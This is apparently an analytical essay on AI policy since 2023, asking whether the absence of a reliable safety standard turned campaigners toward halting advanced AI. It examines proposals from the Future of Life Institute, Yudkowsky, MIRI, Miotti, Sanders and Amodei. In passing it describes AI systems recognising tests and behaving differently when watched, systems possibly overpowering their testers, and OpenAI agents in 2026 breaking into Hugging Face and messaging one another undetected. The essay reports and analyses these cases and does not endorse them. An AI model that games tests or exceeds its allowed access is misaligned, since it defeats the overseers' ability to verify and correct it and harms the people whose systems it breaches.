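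The number of tests needed for "high assurance" can be calculated if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. If it fails independently with probability p each time, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no failures can then be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n, so they need about 30,000 clean trials to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. A laboratory can run that many on a computer. But if the system can recognise a test, even a million clean trials are no evidence of what it will do afterwards.

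An honest authority that takes this seriously would have to refuse every application for a system capable of deceiving it. Aguirre's rule would then amount to a halt, as Hubinger predicted when he described thresholds that nobody could meet. It would differ from MIRI's halt mainly in what it allowed below the threshold. Work on algorithms and chips could continue, which brings back the risk of the sudden jump in capabilities that Belrose and Karnofsky feared at the end of a pause.

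If the authority accepts weaker evidence, the no-standard objection arises again when the developer applies. Another comment on Hubinger's post warned that people under pressure for results would fill the gap with "the appearance of understanding". Officials would face considerable pressure from a company that has spent billions of dollars on chips and wants an answer, and they may settle for whatever tests exist.

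Supporters of the conditional approach can reply that these are the extremes, and that many useful tests lie between them. GPT-6.1 Astra failed one, and a later model might pass it because its developers had fixed the fault. Engineers normally improve products this way when people can survive the failures, and a regulator can tighten the tests after each one. The reply is weaker for a system that might overpower the people testing it, since the regulator could not count on a second attempt. Hubinger's plan does not specify the requirement for systems at that level. Until researchers work out what it should be, his policy and a cap place the same restriction on a developer, provided that somebody other than the developer can enforce it.

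## Whether proposals since 2023 turned the objection into a case for stopping

Among the main proposals since 2023, only those from MIRI and its staff clearly turn the objection that no safety standard exists into a reason to stop. Most of the others either would have experts write the standard during a pause or rely mainly on other dangers. People can also want to halt AI without thinking about safety standards, for example because they fear for their jobs or distrust companies that are racing each other. The argument for a cap could therefore be sound even if it isn't why campaigners wanted one.

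### The reasons given for each halt

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Its signatories complained of a race to build systems that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They also feared propaganda and job losses, and did not want unelected technology leaders to decide such matters.

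The complaint about control resembles Russell's, but the signatories treated a safety standard as achievable. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, so that any system that followed them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. A footnote cites OECD principles as precedent, but these require only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". A system could meet that requirement and still leave plenty of doubt about its safety. Besides a pause, the signatories asked for new regulators, certification, legal liability and public money for safety research.

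The Future of Life Institute later defended the letter by arguing that developers do not know what capabilities or risks their next models will have. It criticised even careful companies for experimenting until a system becomes clearly dangerous and only then considering a pause.

Yudkowsky (2023) replied in the TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that a six-month pause was far too short. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to its present abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the sense of not killing literally everyone, could take at least half as long. The comparison is rough, since the time needed to build something is a poor guide to the time needed to make it safe, but it explains why he wanted a worldwide moratorium with no end date.

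Yudkowsky also wrote that if society held AI to the engineering rigour it demands of a bridge meant to carry a few thousand cars, the whole field would be shut down tomorrow. This turns certification into an argument for a halt, because nobody could meet even an ordinary standard. But he asked for a compute ceiling that would fall over the years, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces, rather than an authority to judge which systems were safe. He was tempted to exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

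The abstract of Miotti's November 2023 treaty justifies a compute cap by the dangers of advanced AI and adds a commitment to avoid an arms race. It does not mention the lack of a safety standard, which MIRI's 2025 draft agreement raises in its sentence about regulators and standards bodies. In its summary of the draft, MIRI writes that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. It also describes a coordination problem, in which no country gains from an AI that escapes control but none wants to fall behind its rivals.

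The Statement on Superintelligence, also from 2025, gives conditions for lifting the ban but no reasons for imposing it. The Future of Life Institute gave reasons when it published the statement, including unemployment, lost freedoms, national security and human extinction. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a global ban rather than a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

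Sanders gave different reasons for his two bills, which came six months apart. The U.S. Senate summary of his March 2026 bill on data centres opens with ten warnings, mostly from technology executives. Six are about jobs, and the others include one about surveillance, one about a Louisiana data centre that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". The summary also quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

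By September the emphasis had moved to control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders says that the companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. The announcement also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Hubinger had hoped that governments would turn such promises into law, and Sanders and Casar would do so by pausing everyone's advanced development at once.

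| Proposal | Main reason for the halt | Does it cite a missing safety standard? | Does it also ask for regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A race to build systems that nobody can control | Indirectly, by asking experts to write protocols | Yes, including audits and certification |
| TIME article, March 2023 | Nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe, and a failure would kill everyone | In substance, through the comparison with a bridge | Only to enforce the halt |
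| Miotti's treaty, November 2023 | The dangers of advanced AI | Not in its abstract | Yes, including safeguards for systems below the cap |
| MIRI's change of strategy, January 2024 | Alignment research is unlikely to succeed in time | In a footnote about lifting a halt | Yes, at least the legal power to shut projects down |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Present methods would probably lead to catastrophe | Yes, explicitly | Yes, for training below the cap |
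| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | None in the statement itself | Indirectly, through its end condition | No |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Mostly jobs, with power use and extinction among the others | Indirectly, by requiring later laws to make AI "safe and effective" | Yes, including approval before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Companies are losing control of their systems | Indirectly, by pausing until a regulator has written rules | Yes, through a new department |

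### How much each proposal depends on the missing standard

Yudkowsky and MIRI both argue for a halt because no reliable safety test for superintelligence exists. If researchers published one, the main argument in Yudkowsky's article would no longer hold, and neither would most of MIRI's case, although MIRI would still want controls on misuse.

The test would also give the signatories of the 2023 letter most of what they wanted from a pause. They wanted a halt so that somebody could write the standard, which is a more hopeful position than MIRI's. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is similar, because its sponsors assume a new department can write adequate rules once it has staff. The Statement on Superintelligence partly shares this position, but its signatories would still wait for public support.

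A reliable safety test would hardly affect the data-centre bill, which deals more with jobs and electricity costs than with safety. The permanent ban in the September bill would also remain, since it has no end condition. This is odd, because Sanders described it as a ban on systems that "humanity cannot fully control", and a system that passed a reliable test would presumably not be one of them. Miotti names a danger in his abstract but doesn't say whether a safety test would remove it, so his treaty doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

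Two other calls from 2026 refer to pacing in their titles: the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally, none of which is a halt.

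Evaluators can start work without a safety standard because they can report what they see, but companies that agreed to slow down together would still have to decide what would end the slowdown. The findings in the U.S. Senate summary of the data-centre bill quote Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, which suggests that competition was the obstacle that worried him.

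### Whether the same people made both arguments

Yudkowsky turned the objection into a case for stopping. In 2021 he had asked Omohundro what a safety theorem would even state, and in 2023 he called for a worldwide halt. His views on the technical problem and on what it would take to stop AI had barely changed. In the 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he had said that even several major governments could not prevent somebody from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. In TIME he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illicit data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

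He had come to think it was worth asking. Friends had told him that people outside the industry often suggested not building AGI when they first heard of the danger, and this gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

Soares had written mainly about research before 2023, so he is a clearer example of moving from research to calling for a halt than of carrying over an old objection to regulation. But in October 2023 he stated the objection himself. The British government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit, and Soares responded in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He argued that it was more important for governments to limit compute and capability, monitor chips in central locations, stop chips from improving and commission independent risk assessments than to collect such policies. He also said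 they needed a plan for when companies reported that they could not safely continue.

Soares deliberately left alignment research off this list. "I doubt that the relevant actors will be able to evaluate alignment progress," he explained, calling this a major roadblock for both companies and regulators. He also considered requiring developers to demonstrate that they understood how a model worked before they built a larger one, which would have been a form of certification. He decided that this would be so difficult for a regulator that it was mostly not worth pursuing, and probably not worth having if it interfered at all with a full halt. Soares therefore uses the no-standard objection to reject certification in favor of an indefinite pause, as the argument for a cap requires.

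Matthew Gray, who contributed to the post, had trouble finding anything in the companies' answers to evaluate. One company offered at most $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another $20,000, and Gray asked whether the difference mattered.

Soares's proposal for independent risk assessment is hard to reconcile with his doubts. If regulators cannot tell whether alignment research is working, it is unclear how the panel of actuaries he wanted could estimate how dangerous each laboratory was. In theory, the panel could set an insurance premium that the laboratory would pay immediately to everyone it put at risk. It could do this without a reliable estimate by assuming a high risk until a company showed otherwise. With a 1 per cent risk of killing eight billion people, and each life valued at $1 million, the premium would be $80 trillion. No company could pay that, so the insurance would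 also amount to a halt.

In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research. Until recently, it had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. It changed its view because its main research effort since 2017 had "largely failed", as Soares had written in December 2020, and because the public and policymakers were more receptive in 2023 than it had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise cites less hope that alignment will be solved in time and relatively more hope for agreements between governments. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the aim more bluntly as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

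The strategy update raises the no-standard objection only in a footnote, which warns that regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to move forward. The footnote also mentions Soares's alternative of working on copying human brains in software or enhancing human intelligence, because the risks would be much lower and success easier to recognise. In early 2024, then, MIRI wanted a halt mainly because nobody had a solution, and the difficulty of recognising one would complicate the decision to end the halt. In the 2025 agreement, the point about regulators became part of the main argument.

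Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, used another footnote of the same update to argue for more technical work in support of regulation, including safety standards. She thought that working out how to regulate with metrics should be a priority for at least the next year or two. She agreed with Soares that regulators lacked good measurements, but she wanted to supply them, whereas he concluded that AI should be stopped.

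Outside MIRI, Russell is the clearest case. In 2019 he called a rule requiring "safe and controllable" AI empty, and in 2023 he signed the letter. But in his statement to the Senate that year, he still looked forward to making provably safe AI mandatory, so for him a pause fitted the old order of research first and regulation afterwards. Omohundro and Hadfield signed too, although Omohundro had proposed mathematical proofs and Hadfield had proposed private regulators. Soares and Marcus also signed, and Marcus later criticised the Sanders–Casar bill. Brooks, who had used the objection to dismiss Musk's call for regulation, is not among the prominent signatories listed with the letter.

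### Other explanations for the turn to halts

People who publish reasons choose ones that will persuade their readers. A senator who wants trade unions to back a bill will talk about jobs, and a statement meant for 50,000 signatories has to leave out whatever they disagree about. MIRI's update is better evidence than either because it compares the organisation's earlier and later views and admits a failure, but it is still MIRI's own account, written after the change. A commenter below the update, who referred to MIRI as "we", said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. That is a direct statement that the conclusion depended on the premise, but it comes from one person.

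Faster progress is the explanation hardest to separate from the objection. According to MIRI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Doing the research first and writing the rules later made sense if Russell's research programme had 50 years to succeed, but with only nine years left, the lack of a standard becomes a reason to stop. Faster progress may therefore have changed what people concluded from the objection without replacing the objection itself.

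MIRI's pessimism about research could also have been premature. Another commenter on the update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought somebody might solve it within ten years. If that guess was right, the failure of MIRI's programme was weak evidence that other programmes would fail.

Public opinion explains the timing of MIRI's change of strategy better than the reasoning behind it. MIRI had expected governments to ignore a call for a halt. Then Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a meeting on AI by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was. A halt began to look like something governments might consider. The poll quoted under plex's post came two years too late to influence MIRI's change, though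 it may have encouraged later campaigns.

Sanders introduced the data-centre bill in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the incidents of that year cannot explain why he first wanted a moratorium. They fit the change in his reasons between the two bills, however. In its September announcement, his office quoted messages that the agents sent one another and complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what they had done. In 2025, MIRI had listed "an alarming crisis or near miss" among the events that might create the political will for a halt. But models also became more capable between March and September, and Sanders gained a co-sponsor in the House, so the incidents may not account for the whole change.

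Party politics is another possible explanation. Axios reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, had both turned against data centres. Such an alliance can support a halt without agreeing on whether anyone could certify AI as safe.

The congressional elections of November 2026 cannot have caused any of the proposals in the table, because they came after all of them. They are also weak evidence of what voters think about AI, since people choose candidates on many issues at once. If a later Congress passes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar wrote before the elections, the results may help explain its passage.
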